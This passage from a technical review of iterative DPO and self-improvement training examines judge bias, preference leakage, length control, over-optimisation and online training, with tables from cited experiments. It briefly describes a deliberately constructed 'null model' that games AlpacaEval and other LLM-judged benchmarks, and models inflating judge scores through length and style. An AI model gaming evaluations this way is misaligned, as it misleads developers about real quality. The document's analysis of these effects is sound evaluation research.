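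The DPO figure is the most relevant to iterative DPO because the student wrote both responses in each pair, and GPT-4o or Gemini only chose between them. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0 alone was 2.7%, which would be less than one point on a win rate of 30%. Leakage is probably larger when the judge's own responses also appear in the training pairs, as in Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). Li and colleagues trained with DPO only once, so it is unclear whether leakage builds up when the same labeller ranks new responses in every round.

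The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small trained classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written a response 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style but keep their meaning, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from tone and presentation, which length control does not correct.

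*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a "null model", which gave the same irrelevant response to every instruction, reached an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. A high LC win rate therefore does not establish that a model's responses are useful. However, the researchers designed the response to cheat, so the result does not imply that DPO would find one like it by accident.

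### Chance

If every comparison is either a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{805}}$$

At a raw win rate of 30%, the standard error is 1.6 points. If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is 2.3 points, so a gap must reach about 4.5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Reducing the standard error of the difference to one point would take about 4,200 instructions.

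Both models respond to the same instructions, so their results can be correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the standard error of the difference to 1.6 points and the threshold to about 3.2. Researchers can calculate the correlation from the individual verdicts, but a reader who has only the two win rates can't.

When comparing models, Tsai and colleagues rightly ignore the standard error that AlpacaEval's software gives for the LC win rate. In their experiments it was never above 0.26 points, while the standard error for the raw win rate was as high as 1.9.

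None of these standard errors includes variation between training runs. Two runs of the same method can produce models of different quality, and most papers train each method only once. Judging the same model on more instructions makes its score more precise, but does not show how well the method would do on another run.

The LC win rate's correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena depends on which models are compared, so it does not remove the problem either. Li and colleagues, who created Arena-Hard, obtained 0.92 for 20 leading models, and *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports 0.82 for nine. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports only 0.30 for another set. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that automatic benchmarks become much less accurate when the models are similar in quality, as they usually are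 in DPO research.

Li and colleagues also measured how often each benchmark can separate two models. They resampled each benchmark's judgements 100 times to obtain 95% confidence intervals, then counted the pairs of models whose intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, AlpacaEval's LC win rate 83.2% and MT-Bench only 22.6%. Because MT-Bench could not separate most pairs even among these quite different models, small differences in MT-Bench scores are weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

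### A re-implementation of DNO

Tsai and colleagues' re-implementation of DNO, published in November 2026, has most of these problems in one experiment. They report the problems unusually openly, so readers can see how much each one matters.

They ran the experiments in the second half of 2024, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. Each model went through three rounds of iterative DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. In the main runs, GPT-4o wrote one of the six candidate responses to each prompt and rated all six. GPT-4o was also the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0. There were two opponents, GPT-4o itself and GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The results are therefore not comparable with the public leaderboard. These are the scores for Llama:

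| Model | LC / raw win rate against GPT-4o | LC / raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% / 35.5% | 49.6% / 62.2% | 2,237 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% / 37.6% | 66.4% / 54.1% | 2,173 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% / 43.0% | 61.4% / 68.5% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% / 44.7% | 64.9% / 71.4% | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% / 48.3% | 70.2% / 74.6% | 3,786 |
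| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4% / 39.9% | 55.2% / 67.6% | 1,873 |

DNO improved in every round on all four measures, and its final raw win rate of 48.3% against GPT-4o is within sampling error of a tie. The 8-billion-parameter model also finished above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on every measure. One round of SimPO had already put a Llama-3-8B model above the 70-billion-parameter version on the public leaderboard, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

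The ranking depends on the opponent. Against GPT-4o, ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset had a lower LC win rate than DNO did after every round. Against GPT-4-0613, it beat DNO's first two rounds. DNO's final lead over ordinary DPO was 3.8, 8.3, 10.7 or 20.5 points, depending on the opponent and on whether the win rate is LC or raw.

The result for ordinary DPO against GPT-4-0613 is strange. Its raw win rate was 8 points lower than the starting model's and its LC win rate 17 points higher, although the average response length had barely changed. A difference in average length can't explain this, so the regression must have fitted a very different relation between length and winning. Tsai and colleagues note that no other model in their Llama comparison had an LC win rate above its raw one against this opponent, but they do not explain why ordinary DPO did.

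Mistral's responses grew from 1,375 characters to 2,424, then 5,365 and finally 7,506, far beyond the usual range. Its length-controlled (LC) win rate against GPT-4o rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, and its raw win rate from 5.5% to 18.5%. Length control changed the final score by only 0.1 points, even though responses were more than five times as long as at the start.

We would expect this if the regression could not separate length from quality. It could also happen if some very long responses won because of their length and others lost because they rambled. Tsai and colleagues report only the average length for this model and did not check how many responses reached the 4,096-token limit, so we cannot rule out either explanation. For Llama, about 5% of the final responses reached or nearly reached the limit.

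In Mistral's third round, both win rates rose by about five points against GPT-4o but fell slightly against GPT-4-0613.

GPT-4o supplied training data, judged the benchmark and was one of the opponents. In each round, its response was the preferred one in 23% to 67% of the new training pairs. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from the model becoming more like GPT-4o. Using GPT-4-0613 as the opponent doesn't solve this, because GPT-4o is still the judge.

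A partial test replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the labeller. The raw win rate against GPT-4o hardly changed, from 48.3% to 47.5%, but the LC win rate fell from 45.3% to 40.1%. GPT-4o may be a better labeller, or training on its labels may have given the student habits that GPT-4o also favours as judge. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and there is no record of which model wrote the extra responses in this run.

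**The components matter only under length control.** Tsai and colleagues also removed parts of DNO one at a time. They used a separate configuration, in which the complete method produced even longer responses:

| Version | LC / raw win rate against GPT-4o | LC / raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete DNO | 43.9% / 41.8% | 69.5% / 64.2% | 5,324 |
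| No responses from GPT-4o | 37.0% / 40.9% | 55.4% / 66.2% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's response always wins | 35.2% / 42.0% | 50.3% / 66.8% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's response wins | 38.0% / 38.6% | 60.2% / 60.5% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% / 41.6% | 50.1% / 67.5% | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the length-controlled (LC) win rate against GPT-4o by 6 to 9 points, but lowered the raw win rate by at most 3. Against GPT-4-0613, three of the four reduced versions had a higher raw win rate than complete DNO. The version without old pairs started from an SFT model, but its LC win rate was lower by a similar amount when compared with a complete run from the same start.

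The two versions with the longest responses had the highest LC win rates. Complete DNO's responses averaged 5,324 characters, yet length control raised its score against both opponents. Unless GPT-4o's benchmark responses were also extremely long, the regression must have estimated that complete DNO did worse when its responses were longer. Its LC win rate would then predict how well it would do without its longest and worst responses. This is only an inference, but it is reason enough not to treat the 6-to-9-point differences as the value of each component. Tsai and colleagues say they have not validated the length adjustment for responses this long.

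Without GPT-4o's responses, DNO is close to ordinary iterative DPO, and its LC win rate against GPT-4o was 37.0%, the same as that of DPO on a fixed dataset. The two runs used different data and different amounts of training, so the equal win rates don't prove that the extra rounds were useless. But they make it unclear how much of DNO's advantage comes from iteration and how much from training on GPT-4o's responses.

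**Run-to-run variation is unknown.** The main DNO run reached an LC win rate of 45.3%, and the complete version in the second configuration reached 43.9%. A third run with the same number of samples and the same rating margin, but with different scripts and a limit of 2,000 training steps per round, reached 37.7%. Implementation details can apparently move the result by six points or more, so a single run per method is weak evidence for a difference of that size.

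SPPO ended at an LC win rate of 31.3% and online DPO at 29.9%, both below the starting model's 31.7%. Tsai and colleagues tried only two learning rates and draw no conclusions about either method. Wu and colleagues had used SPPO to raise a closely related Llama model's score by 16 points. A later paper could still copy these results and report that DNO beats SPPO by 14 points.

The experiment is still good evidence that DNO's recipe makes a GPT-4o judge prefer the trained model, since this happened with two starting models. It is much weaker evidence that the responses improved. According to Tsai and colleagues, the most important missing checks include using a judge from outside the GPT family and comparing responses of matched length.

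### Style control and human votes

Length is only one of the presentation features that affect a judge's verdict. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven judge models with the human voters on Chatbot Arena. Response length was associated with a significant gap between model and human preferences for all seven judges. The length coefficient was almost four times as large for GPT-4.1 nano as for GPT-4.1, so the need for correction depends on the judge. Bold text was associated with a gap in the opposite direction, which a correction for length alone would miss.

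Style control extends the regression approach to formatting. After users wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low on Chatbot Arena, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied style control to the site's human votes, adjusting for length and for markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. Style strongly affected the scores, and adjusting for it changed the ranking, so people, too, evidently reward presentation as well as content.

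For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues also propose ways to reduce the effect of style on the judge. In iterative DPO, a model can learn to use more lists and bold text without writing longer responses. Any resulting gain counts fully toward the LC win rate, whereas a style-controlled score removes at least some of it.

Style control has the same weakness as length control, because it relies on responses that happened to differ in style instead of changing a response's style and having it judged again. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) acknowledges this weakness in a similar adjustment for positive tone. If better answers also tend to sound more positive, the adjustment removes some real quality. Rewriting responses in a different style, as in the preference-leakage experiments, tests the effect of style more directly, provided the rewriting leaves the content intact.

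Blind human votes avoid the main problem with using GPT-4o as both labeller and judge, because people have no special affinity for text from a model that learned from GPT-4o. But human votes still reflect a preference for style, and small samples make them imprecise. Yuan and colleagues' human comparison used 50 prompts, at which a 50% win rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

Tests that score specific abilities don't rely on preferences, and their results can differ considerably from preference-based ones. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between judge models' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment. The results for DNO and iLR-DPO fit that finding, since the trained models' mathematics scores fell while their LC win rates rose.

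## What happens after more rounds

Most comparisons with iterative DPO stop after two or three rounds. In the published runs that go further, scores usually level off or fall, although a self-improvement method should keep working in later rounds.

### Scores round by round

DICE, which labels pairs with the model's own implicit reward, improved in both rounds of its main experiments. In an appendix, Chen, Liu and colleagues report a third round for DICE and for their baseline, in which the same model judges its responses through a prompt. Each cell gives the LC and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

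| Round | DICE, Zephyr | Prompted judge, Zephyr | DICE, Llama 3 | Prompted judge, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.7% / 10.7% | 12.7% / 10.7% | 18.2% / 15.5% | 18.2% / 15.5% |
| 1 | 19.0% / 17.7% | 15.4% / 17.8% | 25.1% / 25.8% | 20.3% / 21.3% |
| 2 | 20.7% / 20.2% | 14.1% / 17.9% | 27.6% / 31.0% | 21.8% / 22.4% |
| 3 | 14.0% / 15.3% | 14.0% / 17.2% | 20.6% / 26.2% | 16.9% / 19.8% |

In the third round, DICE lost most of its gain in LC win rate on both models. Its raw win rate also fell by about five points, so the length correction isn't responsible for the drop. With the prompted judge, LC win rate had already peaked after one round on Zephyr, and on Llama it ended below the starting model's. Chen, Liu and colleagues chose $\beta$ in the first round and kept it for the others, so that value may have been wrong for the third.

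In the SPPO experiments on Mistral, DPO's LC win rate peaked in the second round and IPO's in the first, while SPPO's rose throughout. All three methods do less well on other benchmarks. One of these, the Open LLM Leaderboard, averages six tests of knowledge and reasoning with fixed answers, including GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

| Method and benchmark | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
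|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on Mistral, six-test average | 65.7 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 64.5 |
| IPO on Mistral, six-test average | 65.7 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| SPPO on Mistral, six-test average | 65.7 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
| SPPO on Llama 3, six-test average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 70.3 |
| DPO on Mistral, GSM8K only | 41.9 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 |
| SPPO on Llama 3, MT-Bench | – | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| SPPO on Llama 3, Arena-Hard | – | 31.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |

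DPO's third-round decline on the leaderboard comes entirely from the math test, GSM8K, where its score fell by almost eight points. That is far more than chance would explain on 1,319 problems. The average of the other five tests rose by half a point. SPPO's dip on Mistral is small enough to be noise.

Over three rounds of SPPO, Llama's LC win rate on AlpacaEval rose by seven points, but the model gained nothing on Arena-Hard or MT-Bench. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, who proposed S-SPPO, describe the 1.2-point decline on Arena-Hard as a severe performance collapse. That description is too strong for such a small change on 500 prompts, and Mistral's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.7 to 23.3 over the same three rounds.

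On MT-Bench, which uses two-turn questions, SPPO's first-turn score rose slightly, from 8.29 to 8.36, while its second-turn score fell from 7.73 to 7.49. AlpacaEval evaluates only one response to each instruction, so it would not detect a decline in follow-up replies.

### Over-optimising the labeller

As a policy is optimised against a fixed reward model, the score the model gives it almost always keeps rising, but its quality as judged by people rises only for a while and then often falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) defines over-optimisation this way.

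In the SPPO experiments, PairRM, which had also labelled the training pairs, ranked each round's model above the previous round's for DPO, IPO and SPPO. A developer who tracked only these rankings would have seen steady progress, even as the length-controlled win rates of DPO and IPO fell.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that this can happen in every round, even without an adversary. Suppose a program is scored on a benchmark with a time limit, and it solves ten tasks but too slowly for any of them to count. Each update makes one solution fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. As a safeguard, the paper proposes occasionally re-evaluating with a longer time limit. In iterative DPO, the equivalent would be an occasional check by a better labeller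 than the one used for training.

Retraining the labeller on fresh responses should also help. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of humans so that they could measure the "true" reward exactly. In each round, this large model labelled new responses from the latest policy, and they trained a much smaller reward model on those labels. They then used PPO to train the 410-million-parameter policy against the smaller reward model.

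Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but was still present after four, and the gains of most versions diminished after three. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only those from the latest round. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was robust, although it limited how far the policy could improve. Versions that built on earlier policies often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

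Wolf and colleagues trained small models with PPO, so their effect sizes may not carry over to DPO. But they repeated most settings with eight random seeds, which makes their results more reliable than the single runs common in work on iterative DPO. The usual PairRM recipes never retrain the labeller, so they lack even the partial correction that retraining provides.

DICE updates its labeller each round without outside information, so any error the model learns in one round becomes part of the reward for the next.

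### Winners and losers become more alike

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran self-rewarding DPO on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the winners and losers. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two responses became more similar. They argue that this stops training, because the part of the DPO gradient that separates the two responses obeys

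$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the winner and the loser. If the representations merge and $C$ stays bounded, the gradient vanishes.

A vanishing gradient would explain a plateau, but not the sharp fall in DICE's third round. Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute SPPO's decline to large updates driven by PairRM's overconfidence about near-identical responses, which is nearly the opposite mechanism. Measuring the size of the updates in each round would help to separate the two explanations, because small updates should change the model little, whereas large updates on bad labels can make it worse.

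Wang and colleagues' remedy is to take the winning and losing responses from different versions of the model. For each prompt, the current and initial models each generate seven responses. The current model scores all fourteen, and its own best response is paired with the worst of the fourteen. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which generates seven more responses per prompt. The best of these replaces the existing winner if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the updated pairs.

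Two rounds of this method gave Llama 3.1 8B a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The baseline had twice as many rounds because each round of the new method trains two models. The result supports the idea that greater contrast between chosen and rejected responses helps. However, each round of the new method also chooses among 21 responses per prompt, so some of the gain may come from having more responses to choose from. The method also takes rejected responses from the initial model, which brings back the problem of stale data.

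The same experiments include a loop without losers, in which the model was fine-tuned in each of four rounds only on the responses it had rated highest. Its LC win rate rose from 8.7% to 9.6% by the second round, then fell to 6.6% by the fourth. Shrinking contrast between winners and losers can't explain that decline, so it must have at least one other cause.

### Responses become less varied

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, measured how varied the responses were over six rounds of a loop. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems, then trained it with a mixture of the DPO loss and the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the winners. A response was a winner if its final answer matched the known answer and a loser if it didn't, so the labels were much more reliable than a reward model's.

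In the plain loop, a model's responses became steadily less varied over the rounds, measured both by the share of distinct word sequences among them and by how far apart they were in a separate text-embedding model. Sampling 50 responses per question instead of 10 made the decline larger. Accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and by 2 to 4 on MATH, usually peaking between the fourth and sixth rounds.

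The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 50 attempts barely changed. Qin, Liu and Liu conclude that the loop mainly re-ranks solutions the model could already find, making a correct answer more likely to come first but seldom enabling the model to solve a new problem.

Their remedy has two parts. It keeps the responses from all earlier rounds in the pool, and it chooses training examples for variety. A filter first removes extreme outliers, because selecting for variety alone picked poor responses. An algorithm then repeatedly adds the response that most increases the variety of those already chosen. These are the results with 50 samples per question, from each method's best round:

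| Dataset and method | Distinct word sequences, correct responses | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, plain loop | 0.309 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K, DIVE | 0.448 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH, plain loop | 0.612 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH, DIVE | 0.692 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

DIVE made correct GSM8K responses 45% more varied by this measure, but accuracy hardly changed and the model solved no more problems when given 50 attempts at each. The added variety was evidently in wording and did not extend what the model could solve. These results don't show that loss of variety causes the plateau, since preventing that loss did not raise peak accuracy by much.

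A related pattern is "self-improvement reversal". According to *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), earlier work found that repeated SFT and DPO raised single-attempt accuracy but reduced variety and lowered performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

### Reused prompts and a moving reference

Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that DICE declined because it used the same prompts in every round, though they did not test this with new prompts. Reusing prompts can't fully explain such declines. The DPO and IPO runs in the SPPO experiments got worse even with new prompts in each round, and DIVE kept improving for at least four rounds although it used the same questions six times.

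Drift from the first model is another possible cause, because resetting the reference each round weakens the effective KL penalty. One of the DICE baselines gives some evidence against this. When Zephyr trained for a second round on a fixed preference dataset, its LC win rate fell from 13.4% to 5.0% with the old reference and to 4.6% with a reset one. The collapse therefore didn't depend on the reset. Llama didn't collapse with either reference, so the starting model also matters.

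These explanations predict different results, so one could test them by running DICE's third round several times from the same second-round model, changing one thing each time.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimised labeller | The labeller's score rises while independent judges' scores fall | A new or retrained labeller |
| Winners and losers too alike | Independent judges see little difference within pairs | Losers from an earlier model |
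| Less varied responses | Extra samples add few new correct answers | Choosing pairs for variety |
| Reused prompts | Gains on the training prompts but not on new ones | New prompts |
| Drift from the first model | Losses on skills that the loop doesn't train | A fixed reference, or a restart from the SFT model |

More than one of these changes might help, since the causes can reinforce each other. For example, responses become more alike as variety falls, and a labeller makes more mistakes when the responses are alike.

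### The gap between generating and verifying

In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues measure directly how much a model can still learn from a labeller. Let $J(f)$ be the average true quality of model $f$'s responses. A verifier $g$ scores those responses, and a weighting $w$ makes high-scoring ones more common, or simply discards the rest. The *generation-verification gap* is the resulting gain in quality:

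$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $\hat u_g$ is the verifier's score and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the reweighted distribution of responses. In strict self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. With $w = e^{\hat u_g/\beta}$, one exact round of iterative DPO performs the same reweighting when the reference is reset.

If training reproduces the quality of the reweighted responses to within an error $\varepsilon$, then

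$$\mathrm{gap}(f_t,g) - \varepsilon \;\le\; J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \;\le\; \mathrm{gap}(f_t,g) + \varepsilon$$

Apart from that error, a round can therefore improve the model by no more than the gap, so further rounds can't improve it once the gap reaches zero.

Suppose that, on every prompt, 60% of a model's answers are right, 20% are wrong in ways it can detect and 20% are wrong in ways it can't. Discarding the detectable errors raises the share of right answers from 60% to 75%, a gap of 15 points. If training reproduces this filtered distribution exactly, the model can't detect any of its remaining errors, so the gap in the next round is zero even though 25% of its answers are still wrong.

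Song and colleagues found this pattern when they ran the loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each checking its own answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. In the first round, the two smaller models' accuracy rose by more than the gap. Judged by benchmark score alone, this would look like self-improvement, but the rise exceeded the gap only because training had taught the models to put the answer in the required format.

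Some tasks have almost no gap to begin with. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model tested, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer either.

In the same study, after several rounds the model also solved fewer problems when given many attempts, apparently because it had settled on wrong answers that it accepted as correct. The loss disappeared when known answers replaced the model's own checks, but remained when a 72-billion-parameter model checked a 7-billion-parameter model's answers. That fits DIVE's results. Its labels were correct, and the number of problems solved within 50 attempts stayed stable even as the wording became more uniform. Accurate labels seem to protect the range of problems a model can solve, but not the variety of its responses.

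An outside labeller can keep identifying better responses for longer. The SPPO experiments give a rough estimate of the gain from this selection, because they also score the best of 16 responses as chosen by PairRM. Choosing the best of 16 raised the LC win rate by 5.3 points for the original Mistral model, and by 3.9, 4.3 and 3.6 points after one, two and three rounds of SPPO. PairRM could still pick out better responses after the third round, so a fourth might have helped. But Song and colleagues found that the gain from selection shrinks as the generating model gets stronger relative to the verifier, so a fixed labeller's choices should eventually stop improving the model.

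### What three rounds can establish

Longer runs stop improving at different points. Direct Nash Optimization's six-round run reached a higher LC win rate than its three-round run, but it also used far more prompts. *ImProver 2* (2026) trains models to rewrite formal mathematical proofs through repeated rounds of preference training, keeping old pairs in the data. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, after which performance levelled off or got worse. The paper's explanation is that the model had already learned the most common useful rewrites.

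*EvoCoT* (2025) found similar limits with reinforcement learning on a model's own reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 51.2 to 53.5, then fell to 52.9 in the third round. Llama 3.1 8B improved only slightly in the first round and then declined.

The number of rounds is also a poor measure of how much a model has been trained. DIVE used a learning rate about one-seventeenth of that used for DICE and SPPO, so its six rounds may have moved the model no further than one or two of theirs. Comparing when methods stop improving would also require the number of updates and the KL distance from the starting model.

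Gains in early rounds don't predict later results. On Llama, DICE raised the LC win rate by 6.9 points in the first round and 2.5 in the second, and SPPO raised it by 8.8 and 3.4. In the third round, SPPO gained another 3.6 points, while DICE lost 6.9.

A three-round experiment can show that one method gets further than another with the same prompts, labeller and tuning, but not that it would still be ahead, or still improving, after six rounds. Yang and colleagues require self-improvement to be continuous, with each round building on the last to give "cumulative progress over time". Scores that rise over three rounds are consistent with this, but also with a model that is approaching the limit of what it can learn from its labeller.

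The evidence would be stronger if researchers continued until scores stopped rising, reported the rounds after the peak, and fixed the rule for choosing the final round in advance. Otherwise, they can tune the number of rounds like any other setting, and a method that collapses in its fourth round can appear to keep improving if only the first three are reported.

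## Online training and tasks with checkable answers

Iterative DPO lies between offline DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset, and online DPO, which samples new responses at every update. Let $s$ be the number of updates between samplings. Then $s$ is infinite for offline DPO and 1 for online DPO. It is about 310 in the rounds of Wu and colleagues and about 78 in those of Shen and colleagues. Experiments that vary $s$ show how much a model can gain just from sampling more often.

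### Why fresh responses help

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues tested five possible reasons why online training beats offline training. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judgement, both to relabel four public preference datasets and to score the trained models. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled data. The online policy trained with the same loss (IPO's) on its own responses, which were labelled by a smaller preference model fitted to the same data, so it had no extra preference information. The online policy still reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks, even though the researchers tuned the settings only for the offline runs.

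One possible reason is that online training covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Training on them in random order worked little better than using the original dataset on three of the four tasks, so the benefit of the pairs depends on when the model sees them. Light shuffling did no harm, and performance fell only with much heavier shuffling. This is encouraging for iterative DPO, whose responses are only moderately out of date, but it doesn't establish that a lag of 310 updates is harmless.

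Better responses in the training data did not close the gap either. Offline training on pairs written by the finished online model, which was far better than the starting model, improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. The gap shrank slowly as policy size increased.

The offline models also ranked the pairs in the dataset more accurately than the online models (60–70% compared with just under 50%), but they wrote worse responses. A low DPO loss on a fixed dataset is therefore poor evidence that a model has improved. The order of the data may matter only for losses that contrast two responses, since shuffled online data did about as well as online training when the models trained only on the winning responses.

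### From offline to online in steps

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied $s$ directly and compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each one's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average. It makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Unlike PPO, it doesn't train a separate value model to estimate expected reward.

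All the runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers to problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and each DPO pair consisted of a randomly chosen correct response and a randomly chosen incorrect one. These are the accuracies on three test sets:

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
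| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Sampling every 100 updates worked as well as sampling at every update. Shen and colleagues' rounds of 78 updates fall within this range, though the acceptable lag also depends on the learning rate.

For instruction following, the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, picked the best and worst responses. Each cell gives the score with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, then with GPT-4o:

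| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, LC win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% / 32.0% | 21.3 / 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% / 39.4% | 38.3 / 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6% / 61.1% | 59.4 / 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7% / 58.5% | 60.7 / 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1% / 62.8% | 60.1 / 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2% / 59.1% | 55.0 / 54.3 |

Moving from offline training to $s = 10$ raised the LC win rate by more than 20 points with either judge, while moving from $s = 10$ to $s = 1$ raised it by less than two points. GRPO scored lower than online DPO on three of the four measures and higher on the fourth, so which method ranks higher depends on the benchmark and judge.

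The instruction-following runs used only 1,000 prompts, so with batches of 32 and up to 1,500 updates, a run could pass over the prompts 48 times. The offline model trained on responses from the starting model in every pass, so the 20-point gap probably overstates what ordinary offline DPO would lose with 60,000 prompts. An interval of 100 updates, about three passes, was too unstable to use, so the results don't cover the longer intervals typical of iterative DPO.

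**Why DPO and GRPO score alike.** On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues reset the reference policy whenever they updated the model that generates responses. With $s = 1$, the reference is then identical to the current model at every update, so every pair keeps its starting weight of 0.5 and the gradient of the DPO loss becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

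When GRPO has two responses, a correct one with reward 1 and an incorrect one with reward 0, the average reward is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Without the small KL penalty, the gradient is the same expression with 1 in place of $\beta$, so the two methods move the model in the same direction in this special case.

GRPO normally uses larger groups because, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other responses to the same prompt. Here, accuracy on Math500 was 55.7% with four responses per prompt, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. Training DPO on every pair of correct and incorrect responses, instead of one random pair, made no substantial difference.

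On instruction-following tasks, responses generally grew longer in the online and semi-online runs, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model scoring longer responses higher. To limit this, they divided rewards by length when choosing checkpoints. On mathematics, the length and accuracy of online DPO's responses both collapsed when the reference model stayed fixed. Shorter responses were correct more often at the start of training, so the model could at first increase its reward by shortening its responses. When the reference model was updated, length grew gradually. Labels based on correctness can therefore change response length even though they don't reward length directly.

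**Higher win rates can come with worse mathematics.** Lanchantin and colleagues also tested each online DPO model on the task it had not trained on:

| Model | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0, LC win rate (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Trained on mathematics | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Trained on instructions | 35.0% | 62.8% |
| Trained on both together | 57.3% | 65.6% |
| Trained on mathematics, then instructions | 33.3% | 78.8% |
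| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 67.2% | 43.5% |

The model with the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was the worst at mathematics. It scored 35 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama on that benchmark but solved only half as many mathematics problems. Training on both tasks together avoided this drop in mathematical performance.

### Pairs of correct and incorrect solutions

Problems with known answers remove two of the main difficulties in comparing methods. The label comes from checking the final answer, so the model can't exploit a labeller's stylistic preferences. Accuracy replaces the win rate, so the score doesn't depend on a judge or an opponent. But the label doesn't cover the reasoning, and a solution can reach the right answer by luck.

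Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, applied iterative DPO to such problems. In each round on GSM8K, Llama-2-70B-Chat wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. They formed ten pairs per problem, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and reset the reference every round. They also added a term to the loss that rewards the model for making the correct solution likely:

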